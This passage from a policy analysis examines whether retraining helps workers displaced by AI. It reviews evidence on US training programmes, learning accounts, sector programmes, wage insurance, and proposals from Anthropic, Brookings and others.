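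A universal account can also pay for training before a layoff. In most OECD countries, help during the notice period is largely limited to recording workers' skills and discussing courses, and training starts only after long unemployment. Some schemes that act earlier leave people out. Sweden's Job Security Councils, run by employers and unions, often advise staff before dismissal but generally serve only those with permanent contracts.

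It is unclear whether many workers would use a right to retrain early. People in jobs at high risk of automation are less willing to train than others, and the Dutch vouchers did not lead recipients to change jobs. This right has little value to someone who does not expect to be laid off or cannot tell which occupation to move into.

Limited budgets are one reason to target training money at the workers who need it most. More than half of an ordinary voucher budget probably pays for training that people would have taken anyway, and low-skilled workers tend to use open schemes less than others. When money is short, open schemes also turn people away regardless of need. The Dutch STAP scheme offered up to €1,000 a year to almost any adult below pension age, and the money usually ran out almost as soon as each application round opened. About 214,500 people benefited in 2022, but the government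 ended the scheme after two years because of budget pressure and doubts about its value.

Targeting can also exclude displaced low-skilled workers. Lithuania's pilot accounts pay only for people who are in work and have at least a vocational qualification, because the employment service already funds training for the unemployed. A displaced worker with no qualifications fails both conditions. Croatia reserves 40 per cent of its voucher money for the long-term unemployed, people outside the labour force, and young people who are neither working nor studying. Someone laid off last month must compete for the other 60 per cent. According to the OECD, narrow targeting can also be politically contentious.

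A sensible compromise is to give everyone an account and add more funding for people who have few qualifications or were recently laid off. Governments can check both from school records and dismissal notices, without determining whether automation caused the job loss.

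## Does retraining keep its value when AI can do the new work?

Retraining keeps its value only as long as employers need people to do the new work. In late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can also research, write and analyse data, skills that many office courses teach. They cannot wire a building or lift a patient without a capable robot. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that only about a quarter of American workplaces use AI, so its effects on most occupations may still lie ahead.

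### What has happened to jobs so far

The clearest change is that employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, 2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The study found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses.

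Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the end of the technology boom cannot be the whole explanation. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and part of it opened before generative AI. The gap is also smaller in national surveys.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used one such survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among new American graduates in summer 2026, compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Both results could be right if graduates who miss out on AI-exposed jobs take other work. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022*, reports that many are ending up in retail and food service.

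The pattern is similar in France, where Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI heavily did not differ significantly from employment at other firms.

Layoffs are harder to interpret because the usual counts rely on the reasons employers give. Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 American layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Another count, by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. AI did not become less capable over those five months, so the figures must partly reflect company announcements and the business climate. They also leave out jobs that employers decided not to fill. According to *The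 AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Goldman expects little hiring and few layoffs to continue for another year.

People who lose a job exposed to AI seem to have more trouble than other displaced workers. The Goldman economist Pierfrancesco Mei found that those displaced since 2025 took about a month longer to find work and were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The delay in returning to full-time work was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. Mei classified people by their old occupation, so some of them lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

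A fall in hiring is a particular problem for people who retrain, because they have to get hired into an occupation where they have no record. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people can write down than knowledge that comes from experience, and courses mostly teach the first kind. The payroll figures divide workers by age and not by time in the occupation, so they cannot show whether older beginners, such as a 45-year-old who has just finished a bookkeeping course, are facing the same decline as young ones.

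### Did trainees leave routine work?

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy) analyses about 23 million periods in which people got help under WIOA, the main US federal training law. Most of these periods were between 2017 and 2023, so the records mostly predate AI agents. Among people with usable data, 27 per cent had the same occupation afterwards as before, and 45 per cent were in the same industry.

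To judge whether people ended up better off, Jacobs and Canedy built an index from three changes, each on a scale from −1 to 1:

index = 0.5 × rise in pay + 0.25 × fall in routine mental work + 0.25 × fall in routine manual work.

The last two terms use routine task intensity, which measures how much of an occupation is repetitive, rule-based work. Someone who returns to the same occupation at the same pay scores 0. The median score was 0.01, so the typical participant ended up almost where they started.

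That result is weak evidence about retraining, because fewer than 5 per cent of participants received any. The rest received lighter help, such as career advice and job matching. Trainees did somewhat better. Over three quarters of them had higher real earnings afterwards, 39 per cent had moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29 per cent had moved to work with fewer routine manual ones. About 22 per cent of participants without training had moved to less routine work. The difference between 22 and 39 per cent would be substantial if the training had caused it, although Jacobs and Canedy call the increase slight.

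Their data cannot establish that. Trainees had previously earned about half as much as other participants, often after a temporary fall in income, so their pay would have partly recovered without training. Only about 1 per cent of records contained the occupation codes the index needs, and these probably came from areas with better administration. The index also leaves out people who had no earnings after the programme, which makes the results look better than they were.

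Routine task intensity is a reasonable measure of exposure to the computers and software of those years. It misses AI exposure because language models can also do mental work that is not routine. If a cashier retrains as a paralegal, the new job scores better on the index because it is less repetitive, but AI may be able to do more of it. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this problem. They chose the older measure because AI exposure doesn't show whether AI will replace a worker or make the worker more productive, and because AI had little or no effect on jobs before 2023.

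The jobs that trainees moved into are more encouraging than the index. Before training, the most common occupations were customer service representative, cashier and warehouse or freight labourer. Afterwards, 16 per cent of trainees drove lorries, 5 per cent were registered nurses, 5 per cent were practical nurses and 3 per cent were medical assistants. A language model can do little of this work, although driverless lorries would threaten the drivers' jobs.

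### Did leaving exposed work pay?

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied the same federal programmes by matching about 108,000 trainees with people who had received only help finding a job. Each pair left the programme in the same year, came from the same broad occupation and had similar AI exposure. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on characteristics such as age, sex and education.

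In the first version of the study, trainees from the more exposed half of occupations earned an average of $1,470 more a quarter than their matches in the nine months after the programme. Those who trained for another AI-intensive occupation gained $1,039, or 29 per cent less. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained the most. The researchers found the gains came mainly from the most recent years, when employers were short of applicants, and suggested that a training certificate counts for more at such times.

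In the revised version, which covers 2012 to 2024, the gain for trainees from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Trainees from less exposed occupations had high returns throughout. Hyman and colleagues now attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses in skills that complement AI. An intermediate version reported a similar rise, from $900 to $2,900.

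If a shortage of applicants produced the large gains, those gains should have shrunk when hiring weakened in 2026. If workers gained by leaving occupations exposed to AI, retraining could become more valuable as AI improves, provided the new occupations stay safe. The shortage and the moves out of exposed occupations happened in the same few years, and data that end in 2024 are not enough to tell which mattered more.

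Selection bias probably inflates Hyman and colleagues' estimate of the gain. An extra $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, twelve times the average of about $1,000 in the 56 American randomised trials. Part of the difference arises because the trials include people who never took the training they were offered. But caseworkers decide who trains under WIOA and may choose people with better prospects, and the lottery trial of the programmes' predecessor found no additional benefit from training money over 30 months. Selection bias is a weaker explanation for the increase over time, since the bias would have had to grow.

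Jacobs and Canedy found that, over roughly the same period, the share of participants with a positive score fell from 65 per cent in the 2020 programme year to 48 per cent in 2023. This is consistent with the rising gain from training, because most of those participants did not train. Hyman and colleagues compare people who trained with people who did not. If jobseekers from exposed occupations began to do worse without training, the difference between the two groups would widen even if trainees' own pay stayed the same.

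Neither study isolates people who lost their jobs to AI. Karen Ni, one of Hyman's co-authors, said in an interview published by Harvard (2025) that AI might have displaced some people in the sample, but that others could have lost their jobs for any reason, such as the closure of a regional office.

### How long the gain has to last

A simple model shows how the risk of further automation affects the value of a course. Suppose training raises a worker's earnings by g a year, the gain has a constant yearly probability h of ending, and future money loses value at a discount rate of r. Both the discount and the risk reduce the value of later years, so the expected value of all the gains together is

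g / (r + h).

With g = $1,000 and r = 3 per cent, the result changes quickly as h rises. The last column gives the yearly gain needed to cover the cost of the American trials, about $13,000 per person.

| Yearly chance that the gain ends | Average time until it ends | Value of a $1,000 yearly gain | Yearly gain needed to cover $13,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | It never ends | $33,300 | $390 |
| 4.7% | 21 years | $13,000 | $1,000 |
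| 10% | 10 years | $7,700 | $1,690 |
| 20% | 5 years | $4,300 | $2,990 |

An average American programme therefore covers its cost only if its benefits have less than about a 5 per cent chance of ending each year. But if training raised pay by $12,000 a year, as Hyman and colleagues' latest figure implies, it would be worth about $52,000 even with a 20 per cent chance of the gain ending each year. The disagreement over how much training raises pay matters at least as much here as any forecast about AI.

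Nobody knows the right value of h for a particular occupation. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne put the probability that computers could take over bookkeeping, accounting, payroll and tax preparation at 97 per cent or more. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) reports that American employment in firms providing these services grew by 19 per cent in the seven years after a journal published the study in 2017. A worker who had avoided the field because of the forecast would have made a mistake. But software in those years could not take over a whole day's work, so past growth does not show that bookkeeping is safe from AI agents.

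Gains can also fade gradually, as they did over ten years in Hyman's study of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Before discounting, a gain that falls in a straight line to zero over ten years adds up to the same total as five years at its starting level, which is also the average total in the model when h is 20 per cent.

The model leaves out retirement, which matters most when h is low. For someone with 15 years left to work, a permanent gain of $1,000 a year is worth about $12,100, compared with $33,300 if retirement is ignored. The model also leaves out the wages people give up while they study and the harm from a second displacement. When AI takes over the new job, the worker may lose more than the gain from training, because losing a job again can bring another long spell out of work.

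AI may also lower what people would have earned without the course, and leaving this out makes training look worse than it is. Suppose a call-centre worker on $30,000 could earn $31,000 after a course, a gain of $1,000 a year. If AI pushes call-centre pay down to $27,000 while the new job still pays $31,000, the gain rises to $4,000 a year, worth about $30,800 if it has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year. A course can therefore be worth taking even when the new occupation is risky, as long as the old one is deteriorating faster.

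Studies disagree on whether AI is already reducing pay in exposed jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) estimated that real wage growth declined by 6.7 per cent after 2023 in occupations that use AI heavily. The effects were largest among low earners, and the study detected no job losses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found instead that employment fell while base pay changed little. Either effect would reduce what a worker could expect to earn by staying in the old occupation.

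### Programming courses

Computer programming is a hard test of whether retraining keeps its value, because it was a popular choice for career changers for years and AI agents are now very good at it. The best evidence would be the share of similar trainees who found programming jobs before and after 2023. Job outcomes for computing graduates are only a rough substitute, because graduates are younger than most displaced workers and have studied for longer, so employers would normally prefer them to someone with a few months' training.

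Job prospects for recent American computing graduates have worsened. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026), in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, report an unemployment rate of about 7.1 per cent among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering. Philosophy and art history graduates now have higher employment rates. During the boom, some computing students received job offers without applying. Microsoft, Meta and Google now use AI to write a growing share of their code.

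AI cannot be the only cause, because software vacancies on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and the boom drew in many students who graduated as demand was falling. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, concludes that new research strengthens the case that AI is partly responsible but does not rule out the correction in technology hiring as another cause.

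Timing matters more than the cause to someone choosing a course. A person who started a four-year computing degree in 2021, at the height of the boom, would have graduated into a much weaker job market in 2025. A shorter course reduces this risk because the market has less time to change, but it leaves the trainee competing with unemployed graduates.

Some computing graduates are still finding work, increasingly at small businesses that want help using AI. Jack Zemke sent out hundreds of applications with little success before a civil engineering firm hired him to promote AI among its staff, and a year later he moved to an AI company. Schools told Hollingsworth and Forster that most of their graduates eventually find jobs. Programming knowledge can therefore keep some of its value after AI takes over much of the coding, particularly for people who also know another industry. A displaced machinist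 or accounts clerk might have that advantage over a new graduate, although no study has tested this.

Programming also shows why past wages are a weak guide to whether workers are "AI retrainable". The first version of the paper by Hyman and colleagues used this term for occupations whose workers tended to move to better-paid jobs with higher AI exposure. Between 25 and 40 per cent of occupations qualified, and workers from legal, computing and media jobs ranked near the top. The data came from years when employers paid well for these skills, but a high wage in 2022 does not show whether AI will complement a job or replace it in 2027.

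### Accounts that refill too slowly

If skills lose their value faster than an account refills, the holder may not be able to afford a second course. At the usual French rate of €500 a year, someone who spends €2,445 on an average full qualification needs about five years of work to save for another. If the benefits of the first course have a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, they have about a two in three chance of ending before the account refills. At 10 per cent a year, the chance is about two in five.

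Where workers earn training credit through employment, those who lose the new job also stop earning credit, so retraining again is harder than it looks. Singapore's mid-career credit avoids that problem, but citizens receive it only once, and the training allowance has a 24-month lifetime limit, enough for perhaps two substantial courses.

More training credit would not give workers back the time they spend retraining. Suppose a worker must retrain every five years, each time spending six months studying and three months looking for work. They would be without a full wage for 15 per cent of their career. An older worker might reasonably prefer to take a less-skilled job straight away.

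### Many trainees, few vacancies

Retraining can help each person who does it and still do little for displaced workers as a group. Suppose 300 displaced workers are competing for 100 vacancies, so a third will find work. The government trains 60 of them, and employers hire all 60 first. The other 240 now compete for the remaining 40 vacancies, and only 17 per cent find work. A study comparing the two groups would find that training raised employment by 83 percentage points, even though the total number hired is still 100.

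Real labour markets are rarely this rigid. If a hospital cannot find enough nurses, a newly trained nurse fills a post that would have stayed empty and takes no one else's job. Crowding is therefore worst when vacancies are scarce or when many people train for the same few occupations. Researchers do not usually detect it by comparing trainees with a control group, because the people who lose out may be in the control group.

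There could be far more displaced workers than training vouchers if AI displaces workers on the scale that some forecasters expect. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could displace one in 11 American workers, and that firms are likely to wait for a recession before making most of the cuts (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). An estimate quoted in the Miami Herald puts the total at about 15 million people. Jacobs and Canedy report that about 200,000 people a year receive WIOA training vouchers. Even if the displacement were spread over ten years, there would be more than seven newly displaced workers for every voucher. In a recession, many of them would be looking for work at the same time, when few employers were hiring.

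Expanding the vouchers would not by itself create enough good jobs. Jacobs and Canedy cite an estimate that about 40 per cent of participants already go into low-paid, in-demand jobs with little chance of promotion, such as nursing assistant. Displaced office workers and graduates who cannot find professional jobs may compete for the same work. Less-educated workers would then face more competition even if AI could do none of their tasks.

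### The case for room to move

The opposing view is that workers will still have plenty of jobs to move into, because AI cannot do everything and may increase demand for the work it leaves to people. The employment figures support this view, since young people's employment grew in occupations less exposed to AI while it fell in more exposed ones. The trainees Hyman and colleagues studied also gained mainly by moving to less exposed occupations.

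Construction is the most visible example. Goldman estimates that employment in the types of construction used for data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. In November 2026, when total American employment fell by 6,000, specialist contractors for non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs. But this demand comes from AI companies' investment, and the work ends when the building is finished. An electrician can then move on to houses or factories, but someone who has learned only to install data-centre equipment may have to retrain again.

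Care work depends less on an investment boom. Patients need people to lift, wash and examine them, and an ageing population will need more of this help. The objection to retraining people for care work is low pay. A former cashier may earn more as a medical assistant, but a displaced accountant would probably earn much less, and large numbers of new entrants could hold wages down further.

Workers can also learn skills that make them more productive with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment is flat or rising where people use AI mainly to complement their work. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (April 2026) estimates that AI reduces American job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month overall, after allowing for growth in occupations where AI helps workers and so makes their services cheaper. That is a small loss in a country of over 100 million employees.

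This route is less certain for displaced workers than for people already in such jobs. The growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found was strongest among experienced workers, and a retrained beginner lacks the experience that AI complements. The 29 per cent penalty for trainees who chose AI-intensive work is consistent with this, although they still gained $1,039 a quarter. AI skills are probably more useful to workers in an occupation they already know than in a new one.

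### Who could manage another move

High AI exposure is less threatening to workers who could cope with losing their jobs. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) built an index of workers' capacity to adapt, which combines savings, age, local job opportunities and breadth of skills. The index covers 300 occupations and 92 per cent of the American workforce.

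Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to be better able to adapt. Of the 34.7 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 23.9 million, or 69 per cent, have an above-average capacity to adapt. Many are professionals with savings and skills that are in demand in several industries. Another 3.3 million, or 2.5 per cent of the workforce, are highly exposed and poorly placed to change jobs. They work mostly in clerical and administrative support.

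The size of this vulnerable group depends heavily on the method. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 356 occupations, the group contained 6.1 million workers, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce, though the type of work was the same in both versions. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary of the earlier figures for the Brookings Institution, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported that 86 per cent of the group were women.

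The index is a prediction based on characteristics that ought to help displaced workers, and the researchers did not track how such workers fared. It also uses occupational averages, so it misses differences between people in the same occupation, such as a bank manager with heavy debts or a clerk with a large inheritance. Goldman's research on four decades of job losses to technology supports several of the index's components. Over ten years, younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings as other workers displaced by technology. People who had spent less time in the lost job also did better, probably because their skills were less specific to it.

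Clerical workers already make up a good part of the demand for public retraining. In Hyman and colleagues' first version, the largest group of trainees came from the most exposed fifth of occupations, which included customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, women tended to train for health care or office work, and AI has made office work a much riskier choice. A clerk in her fifties with few savings and one hospital within driving distance may have to choose between a health care course, with too little money to live on while she trains, and another office job that AI can increasingly do.

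## Proposals to change retraining support for job loss caused by AI

A clerk who loses her job to AI may need new skills, an introduction to an employer, money to live on, or more vacancies. Training provides only the skills. Rachel Lipson, a former adviser in the Biden administration, draws a similar distinction in a 2026 paper on young workers, described in Work Shift's *Reforms Worth Making*. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners because applicants lack skills, because employers and applicants can't find each other, because there is too little work, or because beginners cost more than they produce. A policy designed for one of these problems will do little about the others.

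### Sector programmes

People often finish a publicly funded course and find that no employer wants them. Sector programmes try to prevent this by choosing an industry that is short of staff, asking its employers to help write the curriculum, and referring graduates to them. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* describes two of the best-known American examples. Year Up gives disadvantaged young people with a high school diploma or equivalent six months of training in computing or another field in demand, followed by a six-month paid internship at a company. Project QUEST, which began in San Antonio, Texas, in 1992, helps community college students earn a certificate or two-year degree in fields such as health care.

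Per Scholas, which teaches computing in New York, was one of four providers in a trial called WorkAdvance. All four had to keep track of the skills that several employers wanted and how those employers assessed applicants.

All three programmes did well in randomised trials. Year Up's effect on earnings was still large after five years, and Project QUEST's lasted for up to eleven. According to Work Shift, a few sector programmes have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. A $5,000 gain would cover the full yearly loss of the displaced man in Jacobson and colleagues' example. Even if the gain had a 20 per cent chance of ending each year, it would be worth about $21,700 in the payback model. That is well above the $13,000 cost of an average programme, although sector programmes often cost more.

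J-PAL (2022), a research network that specialises in randomised trials, found that sector programmes raised earnings mainly by moving people into higher-paid work, rather than by getting more of them into work or lengthening their hours. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2020) attributes the gains to certificates that many employers recognise and to access to well-paid industries. This approach would lose its main advantage if AI left too few well-paid jobs.

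In November 2021, however, the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service that grades education research, found no effect of Project QUEST on earnings and only a short-term gain from Year Up. Brookings objects that the Clearinghouse ignored results from certain years and left out newer reports with longer follow-ups. The Clearinghouse also combined Project QUEST with two Texan programmes modelled on it. The objections are persuasive for Year Up. Project QUEST's late gains are less certain, because some were statistically significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use.

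One of those two copies, the Valley Initiative for Development and Advancement, shows how hard it is to reproduce a good programme. It helped more students earn credentials but had no significant effect on their earnings after three years. Roodman and Massenkoff write in their review that a new provider may need years to win employers' trust and learn to follow local demand. Year Up has spread more successfully. Its lead evaluator, David Fein, wrote in a reply on the website Straight Talk on Evidence that earnings rose substantially at all eight local sites. But opening another branch of an experienced organisation is easier than founding a new one during a wave of layoffs.

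Sector programmes also screen applicants. Brookings notes that they tend to reject people who cannot read or do mathematics at the level American schools expect at about age 14 to 16, or who seem unreliable. This helps to keep employers willing to hire the graduates. Screening does not bias the trials, because the lotteries included only people who had passed it, but the results apply only to people like them. If 100 displaced workers apply, 20 get in, and each of those earns $7,500 a year more, the average gain across all applicants is $1,500. Many former office workers could pass the screening. Low-skilled workers would often need basic education first, and a programme that admitted them without it might lose its employers.

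Anthropic reports that Roodman and Massenkoff's main recommendation is to expand the most promising programmes now and measure the results, starting with one leading programme for a specific group of workers. That would show whether the gains continue as the programme grows. The choice of industry will matter, because Year Up and Per Scholas built much of their record in computing before AI agents could do so much entry-level work.

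Apprenticeships also start with the employer. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* recommends that governments support apprenticeships and other training partnerships with employers. Apprenticeships make up only about 2 per cent of training under WIOA, according to Jacobs in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*. France more than doubled its apprenticeships to a million in five years by paying employers a large subsidy. But Lipson warns that governments may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway, and France's subsidies have attracted fraudsters.

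### Help for AI layoffs or for every layoff

Roodman and Massenkoff think a separate programme like Trade Adjustment Assistance is worth considering for workers who can show that they lost their jobs to AI, although they call the evidence on the trade programme limited. The idea is attractive because income support gives workers time and can keep the loss of a job, or even a whole occupation, from turning into something worse.

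Leibenluft doubts that a programme should depend on the cause of a job loss. Investigators of trade cases could check whether imports had cut a firm's sales, but AI affects many industries at once, and its part in a layoff may be impossible to isolate. For example, a company whose sales are falling might buy software that lets three clerks do the work of five. If it then laid off the other two, it would be hard to tell whether the software or the falling sales was the reason. The number of layoffs attributed to AI collapsed between May and October 2026, which suggests that employers' own explanations are little help.

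Requiring proof of eligibility also delays help. Workers who qualified for Trade Adjustment Assistance often waited months or years after the layoff for its services, and long unemployment does lasting damage to earnings and health. Leibenluft argues that officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into enrolling eligible ones. He wants a deadline for approving aid, little paperwork, and help that can begin before the layoff.

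Leibenluft is also concerned about scale, because the trade programme's budget never came close to matching the losses from Chinese competition. In 1974 Congress created a trust fund that was supposed to grow with imports, but the government never put it into operation. He suggests reviving the idea for AI, perhaps with a tax on those who profit most from it. He would give all displaced workers much better basic support and add more for people whom AI harms in particular ways. Otherwise a well-paid professional replaced by AI could receive far more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason.

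A list of affected occupations would avoid case-by-case investigations. In 2019 The Century Foundation proposed that the Department of Labor keep such a list and consult it alongside information about each layoff. But lists go out of date. The foundation's report included scores for the share of each occupation's tasks that existing technology could do. Bookkeeping clerks scored 86 per cent, retail salespeople 47 per cent and computer programmers 38 per cent. A list based on those scores would probably have left out programmers, whose work AI agents now do very well.

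The best argument for a separate AI programme is that visible help for people displaced by AI might reduce a political backlash. Leibenluft cites a study by the political scientist Yotam Margalit, who found that job losses to foreign competition cost the governing party more votes in 2004 than other job losses did. The effect was larger where officials had denied assistance to a larger share of applicants. Refusals therefore seem to have made the backlash worse, which is a reason to avoid an eligibility test that many people would fail.

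Cost is the main obstacle to a universal scheme. About 1.1 million Americans a year lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025. Two years of training and income support, at the trade programme's typical cost of $45,000 per person, would cost about $50 billion a year if they all took it, or $12 billion if a quarter did. Jacobs puts current spending on federal training vouchers at about $500 million a year. A universal scheme would therefore need either far more political support than American retraining has ever had or much smaller benefits.

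### Learning accounts in the European Union

Learning accounts avoid the question of what caused a layoff, because the holder already has the money when it happens. The EU's 2022 recommendation also tries to fix some faults of earlier schemes. According to the European Commission's *Reskilling and upskilling* (2026), the recommendation asks member states to combine accounts with career guidance, a register of eligible courses, a single website and paid training leave.

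Countries have been slow to introduce individual learning accounts. The Council of the EU's *EMCO review of the implementation of the Recommendation on individual learning accounts* (2024), by a committee of national employment officials, examined the 14 countries with schemes or concrete plans. Only two had a national scheme in place. Most of the others were starting with pilots, two of them for digital skills alone and one for the construction industry. Seven countries had made their accounts universal or intended to.

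The features that matter most to displaced workers were the least common. Only one country fully allowed people to build up credit over time, so most schemes were closer to vouchers. Most offered no extra credit to those who most needed to retrain, and sent them to the public employment service instead. Only four countries gave all employees paid training leave or replaced their income while they studied. Most schemes relied on EU money and had no secure funding for later years.

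The pilots have not yet shown whether accounts work. The Council of the EU could not even determine take-up in most countries because the schemes were too new. The European Commission must report on the recommendation by 16 June 2027, drawing on interviews, surveys, case studies and national evaluations. It will not be able to identify any effect on pay from these sources unless a country has used a control group. A pilot with more applicants than it can fund could create a control group at little cost by choosing participants by lottery, as researchers did in the Dutch voucher trial.

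EAEA (2022), the European association for adult education, warned that limiting accounts to working-age adults could widen the learning gap between people in the labour force, who tend to be better educated, and people outside it. Fernandes and Kerneïs (2020), in *Towards an Individual Right to Adult Learning for All Europeans*, urged the EU to make accounts inclusive as well as universal and to prioritise guidance.

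### Larger credits and money to live on

The simplest change to an account is to put more money in it for people at risk. Jacobs puts the average US federal voucher at about $2,500, while the programmes in Roodman and Massenkoff's review cost about $13,000 per person. Canada's learn$ave trial showed that a grant of several thousand dollars can lead people to take longer courses.

Bigger credits also attract bad providers. Leibenluft opposes relying on large vouchers because weakly regulated for-profit colleges in the United States have a long record of poor results. Experience in England and France supports this warning. Jacobs adds that WIOA jobseekers must choose among about 75,000 courses from 7,000 providers, with little information for comparing results. More credit would help most if combined with strict checks on providers and published figures on graduates' jobs and pay.

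Funding for courses also doesn't cover living costs while people study. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2021) called for a right to paid education leave, but leave helps only people who still have an employer. People who have already been laid off need an allowance like Singapore's or extended benefits like those of Trade Adjustment Assistance.

Governments disagree about whether people should have to train to receive that income. When evaluators found that many workers in the trade programme took the payments without training, Congress often responded by tying the payments more closely to training. Many workers still did not enrol, because they could not find a good course or did not think training was worthwhile. The Century Foundation proposes giving everyone in the programme at least 52 weeks of extended benefits, and another 52 weeks to those completing a course. People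 who did not train would get intensive help finding work.

That division seems sensible because it lets workers refuse a poor course without immediately losing their income, and because individual help from staff raised earnings in the national trial of the Workforce Investment Act. The risk is that some people stay out of work longer, as may have happened under the trade programme.

### Money without retraining

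If skills lose their value too quickly for a course to pay for itself, it may be better to replace some of the lost income directly. Wage insurance tops up pay in whatever job the worker finds, so it does not depend on predicting which skills will last.

Access to wage insurance raised employment and paid for itself among American workers close to age 50. But Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), a set of proposals for US policy, notes that studies in Canada and Germany had less encouraging results. The payments also replace only a small part of a permanent loss. If a worker's pay falls by $5,000 a year for 20 years, insurance that covers half the gap for two years replaces $5,000 of the $100,000 lost.

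Longer unemployment benefits can help people who cannot find a job. Anthropic cites research finding that extended benefits did little to discourage job search during the Great Recession and the pandemic, and helped families keep paying for essentials. Since 1970 a federal programme has lengthened benefits when a state's unemployment is high, but it can start late and unevenly, so Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Many states also run old computer systems that took months to carry out benefit changes during the pandemic. An automatic trigger for longer benefits would work only if states modernised those systems first.

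Retraining makes least sense for people about to retire. The Century Foundation proposes giving workers within two years of retirement age two years of income support, whether or not they train. A 40-year-old would still face decades of lower pay after that support ended, so for younger workers income support can supplement a good course but not replace it.

### What AI companies propose

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, ties its proposals to the unemployment rate:

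| Unemployment | Main proposals | Role of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that redeploy staff | Grants for sector programmes |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, payments when these run out, rules on the pace of displacement | Subsidised courses in the worst-hit industries |
| Above past peaks | Lasting income support, with new taxes and a universal basic income as possibilities | Small; more public money for paid work such as care and teaching |

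The investment accounts would hold real money, possibly including shares in AI companies, which people could withdraw for retraining, moving house or gaining credentials. In the OECD's terms, they would be closer to individual savings accounts than to learning accounts. Their weakness is that they would grow slowly. At a return of 5 per cent a year, a $1,000 deposit grows to about $1,280 over five years and $4,300 over 30. Anthropic accepts that the accounts would not cushion job losses in the near future. Shares in AI companies would add a risk, because a crash in the industry could shrink the accounts at the same time as it caused layoffs.

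A national unemployment rate is also a crude trigger. Manning and Aguirre's most vulnerable group, mostly clerical workers, makes up about 2.5 per cent of the workforce. If all of them became unemployed, a rate of 5 per cent would rise to roughly 7.5 per cent, below the second level. Anthropic also recommends watching wages, underemployment and labour force participation, but does not say what change in them should trigger more help.

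In October 2025 Anthropic also publicised a plan from the conservative think tank American Compass to pay employers about $10,000 a year for creating formal trainee positions. Like Singapore's place-and-train programmes, it would give workers a job from the start but let firms choose whom to hire.

Julian Jacobs, a policy researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful about public retraining. He argues that policymakers should start by assuming it will probably not help much, and then look for ways to improve it. He suggests that training providers experiment with formats such as hybrid courses and short credentials. Only 7 per cent of WIOA training is fully online. He also suggests that AI companies help governments forecast which jobs will shrink or grow. Better forecasts would help people choose courses, although AI companies cannot reliably predict how quickly employers will adopt their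 products.

AI companies have a direct interest in this debate because they sell the technology that may displace workers, and public help for those workers could make rapid adoption easier to accept. Some of Anthropic's ideas would cost the company money, including possible taxes on AI use and rules to slow displacement. But it would support those rules only in a severe downturn and only if they applied to all firms, and it does not yet advocate any particular tax. In a review published by Anthropic, Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing retraining programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced workers on a large scale, which is an inconvenient finding for a company that wants to present retraining as an easy answer.

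### Who should have to adapt

Some critics think the discussion puts too much of the burden on workers. Leibenluft objects that corporate leaders tend to treat displacement as inevitable and expect workers to "retool". American unions made a similar complaint in the 1970s, when they called Trade Adjustment Assistance "burial insurance". Leibenluft argues that politicians used the programme as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have saved jobs, and that retraining could be used the same way in response to AI. ETUC insists that a right to training must not become an obligation to train.

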